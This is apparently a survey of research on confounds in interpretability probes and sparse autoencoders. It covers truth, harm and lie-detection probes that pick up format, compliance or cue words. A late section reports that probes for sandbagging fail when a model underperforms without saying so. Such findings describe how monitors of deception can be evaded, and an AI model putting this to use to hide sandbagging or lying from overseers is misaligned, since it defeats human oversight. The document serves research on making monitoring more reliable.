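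Outsiders can't examine the pretraining corpus of most leading models, so Shaib and colleagues could only speculate about the source of GPT-4o's sensitivity to sentence patterns. Researchers can train small models on text they control, but this doesn't tell them what is in someone else's corpus.

Some of these correlations come from the world, so they would be in any corpus. People born later start work later, and the two years have a correlation of 0.98 in the Wikidata database. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict such numbers from the hidden states of four models as they processed questions like "In what year was X born?". They then applied each probe to questions about a different number. When applied to questions about birth, the probe trained on career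 start years predicted birth years more accurately than the probe trained on birth years.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the career probe was not very specific even on its own questions. After Takagi and colleagues controlled for birth year, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true start of a career was below 0.2. Most of its apparent success came from information shared by birth year and career start. The corresponding correlation for the birth-year probe was above 0.3. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store well-known facts more firmly and mix lesser-known ones with related facts.

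An analyst can find out which of two correlated features a probe tracks by testing it on a dataset that separates them, without a complete list of the corpus's correlations. For birth and career dates, the dataset would need enough people who started work unusually early or late. The hard part is knowing which features to separate, and one puzzling result suggests there may be far more candidates than anyone would think of.

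### The XOR puzzle

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, took true and false statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the full stop ending each statement. As expected, the probes could detect whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". They could also detect, with near-perfect accuracy, whether it had exactly one of these two features. This combination, called exclusive or (XOR), has no obvious use for predicting text.

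A linear probe can't compute the XOR from the two original features alone. Suppose a and b are 1 when their feature is present and 0 otherwise, and the probe computes the score ua + vb + c. The scores for "only a" and "only b" add up to u + v + 2c, and so do the scores for "both" and "neither". The first two therefore can't both be positive while the last two are both negative. For a probe to find the XOR, the hidden state must contain something more than the sum of a direction for "Alice" and a direction for "not".

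If models encoded the XOR of any two features, they would presumably also encode XORs of XORs. N basic features give 2ᴺ − 1 different XORs, counting the features themselves, which is over a million for N = 20. Probes would also become unreliable. Suppose an analyst trains a probe for truth using only statements about geography. In this dataset, the XOR of "true" and "not about geography" always matches truth, so the probe will use the XOR as well as truth. On statements about chemistry, the XOR is the opposite of truth.

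How much harm this does depends on how strongly the model encodes the XOR. Let truth be a = ±1 along a direction of strength s, and let the XOR be ±1 along a perpendicular direction of strength t. A probe that points from the average false state to the average true one gives a score proportional to

- a(s² + t²) on geography, where the two agree
- a(s² − t²) on chemistry, where they disagree.

If the XOR is as strong as truth, the second score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If the XOR is half as strong, the probe still gives the right answer, but with 60% of its former margin. In either case, the geography dataset would show no confound, because a feature that never varies within it can't correlate with the labels.

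Probes often transfer to new kinds of data, which suggests that basic features are usually stronger than their XORs. In Marks's data, "not" was visible in the first principal component and "Alice" in the third, but their XOR appeared only from about the sixth component onwards. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's.

It is less clear why the XOR is there at all, though it seems unlikely to be just a by-product of the activations having many dimensions. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they reached at most 75% accuracy on the XOR, which a probe can get by answering "yes" whenever at least one of the two is present. However, simulations with small random networks produced decodable XORs when the input contained many copies of each feature, and features in a trained model may be similarly redundant.

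Interference is another possible explanation. If the same part of the network helps to encode both "Alice" and "not", it may contribute a little less to each when both are present. The network's state would then differ slightly from the sum of their separate effects, and a probe could use the difference to detect the XOR. This would explain why the XOR is weak and suggest that XORs of three or more features are weaker still.

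Or the model may compute many combinations because some of them turn out to be useful. Its early layers run before it has worked out what the text requires, so it could make sense to prepare a wide range of combinations and ignore most of them later. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that this needn't cost much. It describes a network layer that computes whether both members of a pair are present, for many pairs at once, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. A linear probe can then get the XOR from

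XOR(a, b) = a + b − 2 · AND(a, b)

This is a construction by hand, so it establishes what a network could do and leaves open what pretrained models do.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number of features a hidden state can hold in linearly readable form grows exponentially with its dimension, provided that only a few are active for any given text. A model may therefore have room for many XORs, but the full set violates this condition, because just over half of the 2ᴺ − 1 XORs are true whenever at least one of the N basic features is present. So the proof gives no reason to expect that models encode all of them, and the experiments tested only pairs.

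Some XORs also have a natural meaning. In "The city of Chicago is not in Canada", the city and country don't match, but the statement is true. The two match in true affirmative statements and in false negated ones, so whether they match is an XOR of truth and negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truth probes on simple affirmative statements and found that they separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Plausibly, the early layers encode whether the city and country match, and only later layers combine this with the "not".

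### What changes with model size

A larger or better-trained model could make the intended concept easier to find. Warstadt and colleagues similarly found that more pretraining text shifted models from surface features towards grammar. Bao and colleagues tested truth probes in eight Llama models. They trained the probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements, across six topics. They counted any AUROC above 0.5, the level expected by chance, as a success on that topic.

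| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with and without chat training | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without chat or instruction training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models encode truth more consistently. Size can't be the only cause, because Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the larger but older Llama-2-13B. They probed each model at only one layer, and the failure on negated statements depends on the layer, so the smallest model might have done better at a later one.

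Other results also suggest that large models encode more than surface correlates. Li and Kim trained probes on one kind of grammatical error in models of up to 14 billion parameters, then tested them on other kinds and on sentence sets that differed in plausibility, truth or vividness rather than grammar. The probes worked on many of the other errors, and the correlated properties could not fully explain their success. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), spam probes trained on emails tended to do better on text messages in larger Qwen3 models.

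However, larger models brought almost no improvement in predicting language learners' proficiency on new data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* included three Qwen3 models with the same architecture and training data. The table gives the average agreement with the official grades across five kinds of probe, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Parameters | Same text collections, best layer | New collection, best layer | New collection, all layers |
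|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.684 | 0.427 | 0.384 |
| 4 billion | 0.705 | 0.452 | 0.372 |
| 8 billion | 0.712 | 0.453 | 0.352 |

The gap between the first two columns is about 0.26 for all three models. Averaged over all layers, scores on new collections fell slightly as model size increased, though much of that drop comes from an unusually poor linear regression probe on the largest model. A different model, E5-Large, scored highest on new collections, at 0.481, with only 0.6 billion parameters.

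Truth probes can fail in similar ways in small and large models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. But a probe trained on one kind of lying, in which the context reversed what counted as a lie, scored about 0.28 on plain true and false statements. The pattern was similar in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each, so the failure was at least partly due to narrow training data.

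Model size may also affect how well a probe predicts what the model will do. Takagi and colleagues asked models questions with numerical answers, and put several questions and answers about other places or people before each one. The models' answers shifted towards the average of these irrelevant numbers, especially in smaller models. The numbers also shifted a probe's predictions from the hidden state. Larger models had a wider gap between how closely the probe's predictions followed the irrelevant numbers and how closely they followed the model's answer. A probe on a large model could therefore detect an influence that barely affects the output.

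Some confounds come from the analyst's data and persist whichever model the analyst uses. von Klinski and colleagues repeated their lie-detection tests on Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, using true and false answers given under the same role-play prompt. The earlier probes failed on these models too, often more severely than on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included answers at odds with the instructions, so that it could not use obedience as a stand-in for truth. Its AUROC stayed at or above 0.900 on all three models. The hidden states already contained the information, but the older training data did not require the probes to use it.

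Larger models can also learn accidental correlations from their fine-tuning data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same example answers. In these examples, replies in Malay or Indonesian happened to be short, and the format of some mathematical solutions depended on whether the question included an invented life story for the user. All three models learned these associations. The smallest was the most consistently affected, but there was no clear trend with size. Even in the 405-billion-parameter model, a probe meant to detect conciseness could detect Malay instead.

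## Probes that detect a correlate instead of the concept

The conciseness probe could detect Malay because conciseness and Malay occurred together in the fine-tuning data. When two features coincide, the labels don't distinguish between them. Which one a probe detects then depends largely on how strongly the model encodes each, and the probe often detects language, style or format instead of a concept such as lying or harm.

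### Which of two coinciding features a probe follows

Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B have made it fairly predictable which of two correlated features a classifier will learn. Researchers took 37 features of text, such as its language, its tone and whether it contains a false claim, and combined them in 663 pairs. For each pair, they trained classifiers on passages that had both features or neither, then tested them on passages that had only one. For example, one training set contained Spanish passages with program code and English passages without code, and the test passages were English with code and Spanish without. Some classifiers were fine-tuned copies of the model, and others were linear probes on its hidden states, averaged over the whole passage.

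The researchers then gave each feature a single number, its strength S, such that

D(A, B) ≈ S_A − S_B

where D(A, B) measures, in log-odds, how strongly the classifier follows feature A rather than B on the test passages. Chess ratings predict the result of a game in a similar way. For linear probes, strengths computed from all the other pairs predicted the winner of the remaining pair 96.5% of the time.

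A short calculation explains why one number per feature can be enough. Suppose that code shifts the average hidden state by a vector a, and Spanish shifts it by a vector b. The averages of the two training classes then differ by a + b, and a simple probe measures how far a passage lies along that direction. Relative to the point midway between the two training classes, English passages with code lie at (a − b)/2 on average, so their score is

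(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/2

If code causes a shift of length 2 and Spanish a shift of length 3, the score is −2.5, so the probe groups English code with English prose and therefore classifies by language. Any overlap between the two directions cancels out, so each feature's strength is half the squared length of its shift. The earlier calculation for truth and its XOR is a special case in which the directions are perpendicular.

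The measured strengths fit this account well. Probes strongly favoured language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest features. The ranking was almost identical in four other models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Averaging over a passage favours features that affect every token, such as language, over more local ones, such as a single false claim. But making the weaker feature more blatant, for instance by filling a passage with absurd falsehoods, changed which feature the probe relied on in only one of the 663 pairs. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also barely affected the probes, although it usually shifted fine-tuned models toward that feature.

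A weak feature may still be easy to decode once the training data include passages in which the two features do not occur together. The number of such counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. These findings are tentative because AI tools did most of the work on the experiments. The researcher in charge thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

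### Reasoning types that each came from one dataset

An analyst can't run this kind of test if the features coincide in all the available data. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied such a case with Qwen3-14B. They wanted to know whether the model has distinct internal states for three types of reasoning. Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. They took 250 tasks of each type, all of one type from the same dataset:

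| Reasoning type | Dataset | Task | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | Logic question about a passage | 4 |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | Science question | 4 |
| Abductive | αNLI | Choose the hypothesis that explains two observations | 2 |

Linear probes were trained at every layer on the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy in cross-validation. The three types also formed clearly separate clusters. Researchers often take such results as evidence that a model represents the types differently.

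The probe could equally well have learned to recognise the datasets. A probe for the dataset necessarily scored 100% too, because its labels divide the tasks in exactly the same way. One clue to the dataset is the number of answer options, which alone would let a classifier identify every abductive task and guess between the other two types, for an accuracy of 66.7%. Sahoo and colleagues report only 33.3% for a classifier of this kind, which suggests a problem with that check. There must have been other clues too, since a probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly after they left out αNLI.

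In their main test, Sahoo and colleagues removed information about format from the hidden states. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict each hidden state from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted this prediction and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

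That conclusion does not follow, because the procedure would have produced the same drop if the model did encode reasoning type. Ignore the ridge penalty for a moment and consider only the dataset as a predictor. The best prediction for each task is then the average hidden state of its dataset, so the residual is

rᵢ = hᵢ − (average h of the dataset that task i came from)

These residuals average zero within each dataset, because least squares makes the residuals sum to zero within every group that has its own indicator. Adding the number of options and the response length to the regression does not change this. Each dataset supplied only one reasoning type, so the residuals also average zero within each type.

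A logistic probe can't learn anything from classes with equal averages. Start with a probe whose weights are all zero, so that it gives each type a probability of 1/3. Let yᵢₖ be 1 if task i is of type k and 0 otherwise. The slope of the probe's loss with respect to the weights for type k is

Σᵢ (1/3 − yᵢₖ) rᵢ = (1/3)(sum of all residuals) − (sum of the residuals of type k) = 0

The loss of a logistic probe is convex, so a point with zero slope is the minimum. Here the slope is zero when the weights are zero, so the best probe has zero weights and does no better than chance. In practice, the ridge penalty and the cross-validation splits leave small differences between the averages, so the measured accuracy can differ slightly from 33.3%.

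If Qwen3-14B encoded deduction by adding the same vector to the hidden state of every deductive task, that vector would be part of every LogiQA state and therefore part of the LogiQA average. Subtracting the average would remove the vector along with the traces of LogiQA's format. We therefore can't tell from the 100% or the 33.5% whether the model encodes reasoning type or only the dataset.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed genuine information, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length, not the dataset. This would not settle the question either. Removing the number of options erases the average difference between αNLI and the other two datasets, whatever caused it. A difference between LogiQA and ARC remains, but these differ in wording and subject matter as well as in reasoning type.

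To tell whether a probe detects reasoning type or format, we would need tasks in which the two vary independently, such as deductive and abductive problems with the same layout and vocabulary. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* used a similar design to study evaluation awareness, a model's supposed ability to recognise that it is being tested. It varied the context (test or ordinary use) independently of the prompt's format as far as possible. The probes mostly tracked the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts.

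### Steering towards another type of reasoning

Sahoo and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't rely on the residuals. They computed the direction from the average hidden state of one reasoning type to that of another, and added a vector in this direction to the states at layer 32 while the model worked. They tried this on at most 15 problems that the model had previously got wrong. The model now solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of equal length. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives

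p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286

So the test did not clearly show that the chosen direction had a special effect. But with only 15 problems, the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one problem, and the test could easily have missed a real effect.

The paper also compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each of the three types. The closest description was the intended one for 42.5% of the tasks, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. This is presented as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way on all three kinds of task. But sampling error on several hundred tasks is only about two percentage points, so the written reasoning did differ somewhat in the expected direction. Because the comparison used hidden states, the difference could also come from subject matter.

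Even with better data, a linear probe's failure would be limited evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes.

### Harmful requests and alarming words

Several research groups have proposed probes as filters for harmful requests, because probes often score close to 100% on held-out examples. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined what such scores measure by training probes on the hidden states of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out examples from the same sources.

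The classifiers performed much worse on new collections. Those trained with BeaverTailsEval recognised between 10.5% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and those trained with ForbiddenQuestions between 0% and 7.5%. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so these figures alone could mean that the classifiers still ranked requests correctly but their threshold for flagging one was too high. For Llama-3.1-70B, that can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 5.4% of Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions, but only 0.5% of HarmBench.

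A probe trained to detect harmful requests may detect sentence form instead. If the harmful training examples are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly commands, the probe can succeed by telling questions from commands. It would then miss a harmful request phrased as a command.

To test the influence of form, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in requests with harmless ones while keeping each sentence's structure and length. A classifier that tracks harm should classify the results as harmless. GPT-4o then rephrased these harmless sentences with a different structure. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests.

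| Model | Original requests | Harmless rewrites | Rewrites with a new structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The classifiers flagged about three quarters of the harmless rewrites as harmful, but far fewer after the structure changed. They evidently responded more to a sentence's form than to what it asked for. A small non-linear network also scored only about 23 to 30% on the harmless rewrites for Gemma, so the problem was not limited to linear methods.

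The rewrites are an imperfect control. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that look or sound like the original words, which could produce odd sentences and preserve some of the original spelling. Hidden states encode spelling, so the remaining letters may have caused some of the false alarms. The rephrased sentences could also have passed because they resembled Alpaca, rather than because they had lost a particular structure.

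Individual words caused false alarms too. The XSTest question set includes harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The classifiers flagged between 40% and 80% of these harmless questions.

Much of this was predictable without looking at hidden states. A simple classifier that counted words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, and usually above 95%. High scores on these datasets therefore don't require a representation of harm, though the probes may not have used the same clues as the classifier. Probes on the hidden states after the first layer, where little context has been mixed in, already reached 94 to 98% accuracy.

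The models themselves could tell harmful requests from harmless ones when Wang and colleagues asked them directly. Gemma-3-4B correctly classified 99.2% of AdvBench, 98.5% of HarmBench and all of Dolly, and the other two models they asked did about as well. The classifiers' failure on new data therefore doesn't show that the models lack the concept. But a model may compute whether a request is harmful only when prompted to, so the hidden states from the original request may not contain the answer.

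A later study, *The Illusion of Intent*, reports an even sharper drop for probes for malicious intent. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the most predictive words were removed. Random guessing would give about 0.5, so the probes were usually scoring harmless prompts as more malicious than malicious ones, perhaps because the harmless prompts now contained more of the words the probes detected.

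### Language proficiency and where a text came from

The source of a language learner's text is a strong clue to the learner's proficiency. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* combined nine collections of learners' texts in seven languages, graded from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). In the Italian collection, 775 of the 806 texts were graded A2 or B1, the second and third levels. In one of the two English collections, 487 of the 488 texts were graded B1 or above. A probe that recognised only the language and topic could therefore rule out several grades.

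Simple measures of length also predict the grade. A classifier that used only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words reached an agreement of 0.446 with the official grades on held-out texts of the same kind, and 0.336 on collections left out of training. The probes' average lead over this classifier shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so about 70% of what the hidden states had added did not carry over to new collections.

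Some of that loss may not be due to confounds. Five of the nine collections were the only ones in their language, so leaving one of them out also meant testing the probe on a new language, in which the model might encode proficiency differently. The grades were also not fully comparable, so even a perfect probe of proficiency would disagree with some of them. For one Portuguese collection, the grades came from the course the learner attended, and for one English collection, they came from judges who compared essays in pairs.

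### Lies told in character

In their lie-detection experiments, von Klinski and colleagues also tested which correlates the probes follow. Besides the flat-earther, they wrote prompts for 14 other characters, such as a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe, and collected 1,486 questions on which a character's beliefs conflict with the facts.

In the shared-persona version of the test, the plain assistant's true answer and the character's false answer both appear under the role-play prompt. The researchers define a lie by what the plain assistant believes, so a flat-earther character's sincere claim that the Earth is flat still counts as a lie.

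The study tested nine earlier linear probes, which differed mainly in their training data. One was trained on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. Both classes contained the same statements, so only the instruction distinguished them. On Llama 3.3 70B, this probe's AUROC was 0.862 with separate prompts but 0.438, slightly worse than chance, in the shared-persona test. It probably detected something about the instruction.

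The true answer in the shared-persona test also goes against the character's beliefs, besides being less likely and disobeying the prompt. To examine these three possible confounds, von Klinski and colleagues built a dataset for each, in which the false answer has the advantage:

- **Likelihood.** A quiz awards points for wrong answers, and the model sees many rounds of wrong answers before the final question. The wrong answer was the more likely one in all 100 test pairs.
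- **Persona belief.** The prompt introduces a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, and leaves open whether the answer should agree with her.
- **Instruction compliance.** As in the sums with square brackets, only the wrong answer has the format that the prompt requires.

The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for six of the earlier probes and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained.

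| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Characters with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
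| Answers that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.5 on compliance. The ninth scored 0.956, but it ranked most lies above true answers when each had its own prompt, so its scores seem to be reversed. The probes learned a mixture of truth and compliance, and compliance has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

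Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the model's own training explains why a probe trained on simple statements about cities and Spanish words picks up compliance. Developers train chat models to be honest, so a false statement departs from what the model is supposed to do, even without an explicit instruction. If this explanation is right, an analyst could not have found the confound by inspecting the probe's training data.

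The three datasets do not isolate their confounds perfectly. A correct answer in forbidden brackets is probably also a very unlikely output, so the compliance test may partly measure likelihood. But likelihood can't explain every failure on the compliance test, because two of the probes that failed it had a perfect score on the likelihood test. A probe could also pass the likelihood test by checking whether the response matched the prompt, because the prompt gave the correct answer to each quiz question.

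### A retrained lie probe and an unexplained failure

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple true and false statements, plus questions for which the prompt demands a wrong answer. For example, the prompt tells the model to always answer "No" and asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both possible answers, labelled by whether they are correct. The wrong answer obeys the instruction and is also far more likely, so a probe that tracked compliance or likelihood instead of correctness would misclassify these examples.

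The researchers point out that the probe's perfect scores on the three confound datasets are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to separate truth from these confounds. The 0.976 in the shared-persona test is more informative, since the training data contain no role-play and cover very different questions. But truth conflicts with compliance and likelihood in that test too, so the result is little evidence of how the probe would handle a confound that its training data did not separate from truth.

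The added questions do seem to have caused the improvement. A version trained only on cities and Spanish vocabulary scored 0.975 in the shared-persona test with the forced wrong answers included, and 0.885 without those answers. The choice of token also mattered. Reading the marker at the end of the model's turn, instead of the last token of a plain statement, raised the probe's score from 0.607 to 0.898.

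Some of the failures could come from the artificial set-up, which presents an answer the model gave under one prompt as if it had given it under another. As a control, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers under the plain assistant prompt, so that the false answer was the one moved from another prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe still scored 0.991, and the average AUROC across all the probes, including the new one, was 0.798, compared with 0.676 in the shared-persona test. Moving an answer to another prompt therefore does not by itself explain the failures. However, the true answer in this control is also the likely and compliant one, so the confounds help the probes.

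Results on Gemma 4 31B suggest that the list of confounds is incomplete. On the three confound datasets, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance. It also scored 1.000 with separate prompts, but only 0.171 in the shared-persona test, where both answers came from the same character and the probe usually ranked the lie as the more truthful one.

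von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounds probably remain to be found. Another possibility is that the probe tracks lying from the character's point of view. A flat-earther who says that the Earth is round contradicts his own beliefs, and by that standard the true answer is the lie. The persona-belief dataset should have revealed this, but it only describes a character's private opinion about a multiplication, which may affect the hidden states much less than a role the model has fully adopted. On this reading, the probe would be measuring a different concept of lying, and the low score would partly reflect the definition that the researchers chose.

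### Statements a model cannot know to be true or false

Truth probes also confidently label statements that a model has no information about. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) wrote statements about invented places, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." No text mentions these names, so a model has no grounds to treat the statements as either true or false. They trained three existing kinds of probe on true and false statements about real things, in 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They also calibrated the probes' scores so that a probe could withhold a label when its confidence was low.

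The probes confidently labelled many of the invented statements as true or false. A probe that measured how strongly the model's knowledge supports a statement should have given the invented ones scores in the middle. The probes also did worse on topics that were not in their training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the probes' directions reflect truth only partly and also pick up spurious correlates.

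They blame three common assumptions. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single direction. The second is that the analyst's labels match what the model has learned. A model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for encoding "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, so a probe trained on such statements may learn some other difference between the statements labeled true and those labeled false. The third assumption is that the last token carries all the information about truth.

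Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe examines every token and has separate outputs for true, false and neither. It did better on familiar topics and transferred better to new ones. They infer that language models encode a third signal, distinct from truth and falsehood, but this inference may also be confounded. The "neither" statements are the ones with invented names, so a probe could recognise them by unfamiliar spelling. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements need further validation as stand-ins for what a model does not know. Statements that combine familiar names with facts the model has never seen would be a better test.

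They also shifted hidden states along the probes' directions and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct ending compared with a random one. The standardised effect was 0.439 for their own probe and 0.411 for an earlier one that transferred poorly between topics. A direction that measures truth unreliably can therefore influence a model's output about as much as a more reliable one.

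### When the text describes the behaviour

The correlate can also be a plain description of the behaviour. Suppose a system prompt tells a model to sandbag, or do badly on a test on purpose. A probe for sandbagging may detect the instruction in the prompt, or a remark about it in the model's written reasoning, and miss the same behaviour in a model that never mentions it.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. When the researchers filtered out the tokens that revealed the behaviour, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89.

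The sandbagging probe's AUROC of 0.51 is practically chance, so the probe was useless in the one case where reading the model's text would not have revealed the sandbagging either. Models that sandbag without saying so may still encode that they are sandbagging, but along a direction that the probe did not learn. Finding that direction would require labelled examples of silent sandbagging, which are hard to collect from a model that nobody has deliberately trained to sandbag silently.

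## Sparse autoencoders and single neurons that respond to cue words

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from ordinary text without labels. But an SAE has tens of thousands of features, and analysts usually use labels to search these for a concept such as reasoning, so their findings can still be confounded.

### Training an SAE

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a long list of numbers z, one for each SAE feature, most of which are zero. Each SAE feature also has a direction of its own. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results to rebuild the hidden state:

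z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of W_dec are the directions d₁, d₂ and so on. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the number of active SAE features and with how active they are. A larger λ gives fewer active SAE features and a less accurate reconstruction. Instead of using this penalty, some newer SAEs keep only the K largest activations.

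Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. On average, 85 features were active at a time, and the reconstruction explained 84.2% of the variation in the hidden states.

Neither term of the objective measures meaning. Training favours SAE features that reduce the error often enough, and therefore favours frequent patterns. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial hidden states built from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. Three of them explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%.

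### Contrasting two sets of texts

To find SAE features for reasoning, researchers typically run a model on texts with and without reasoning and pick the features that are more active on the texts with reasoning. For example, *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein) compared maths problems under a prompt for step-by-step reasoning with the same kind of problems under a plain prompt.

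Galichin and colleagues first chose ten words that suggest uncertainty, reflection or exploration and that appear much more often in solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 model than in reference solutions to the same problems. They then scored each SAE feature by how much more active it was around these words than elsewhere, favouring features that responded to many of the ten. They inspected the top 200 by hand and kept 46.

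Any difference between the two sets of texts can get an SAE feature selected. A common measure of the contrast is Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation. Suppose an SAE feature only detects the word "wait", with an activation of 1 if a passage contains it and 0 otherwise. If 30% of the reasoning passages and 2% of the others contain "wait", then

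d = (0.30 − 0.02) / 0.34 ≈ 0.83

That is a high score for this kind of research. In the main experiments of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the 100 best candidates had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04. A detector of mathematical notation could score just as well. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) ranked SAE features by a similar contrast and examined two that separated the classes well. One responded to mathematical symbols, and the other to common function words and words such as "think" and "remember".

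### Why sparsity can favour a fixed cue

Ma and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty makes the problem worse. They model the hidden state of a reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue, such as "wait", that is the same in every reasoning text. The random vector g represents everything that varies between these texts, including their wording and how they divide a problem into steps. It has an average squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions. The numbers a and b set the sizes of the two parts.

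They also assume that the SAE already has exactly the right directions, all perpendicular to each other, so that any loss must come from the penalty. The objective then splits into a separate problem for each direction. If the hidden state extends a distance x along a direction, the SAE chooses the z that minimises

(x − z)² + λ|z|

For x above λ/2, the minimum is at z = x − λ/2. If x lies between −λ/2 and λ/2, the minimum is at zero, so the SAE drops that direction altogether. The cue therefore shrinks from a to a − λ/2. The varied part has a typical size of only b/√(k − 1) in each direction, so when k is large, almost all of it falls below the threshold. The theorem states that the expected squared length of what remains is at most

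b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

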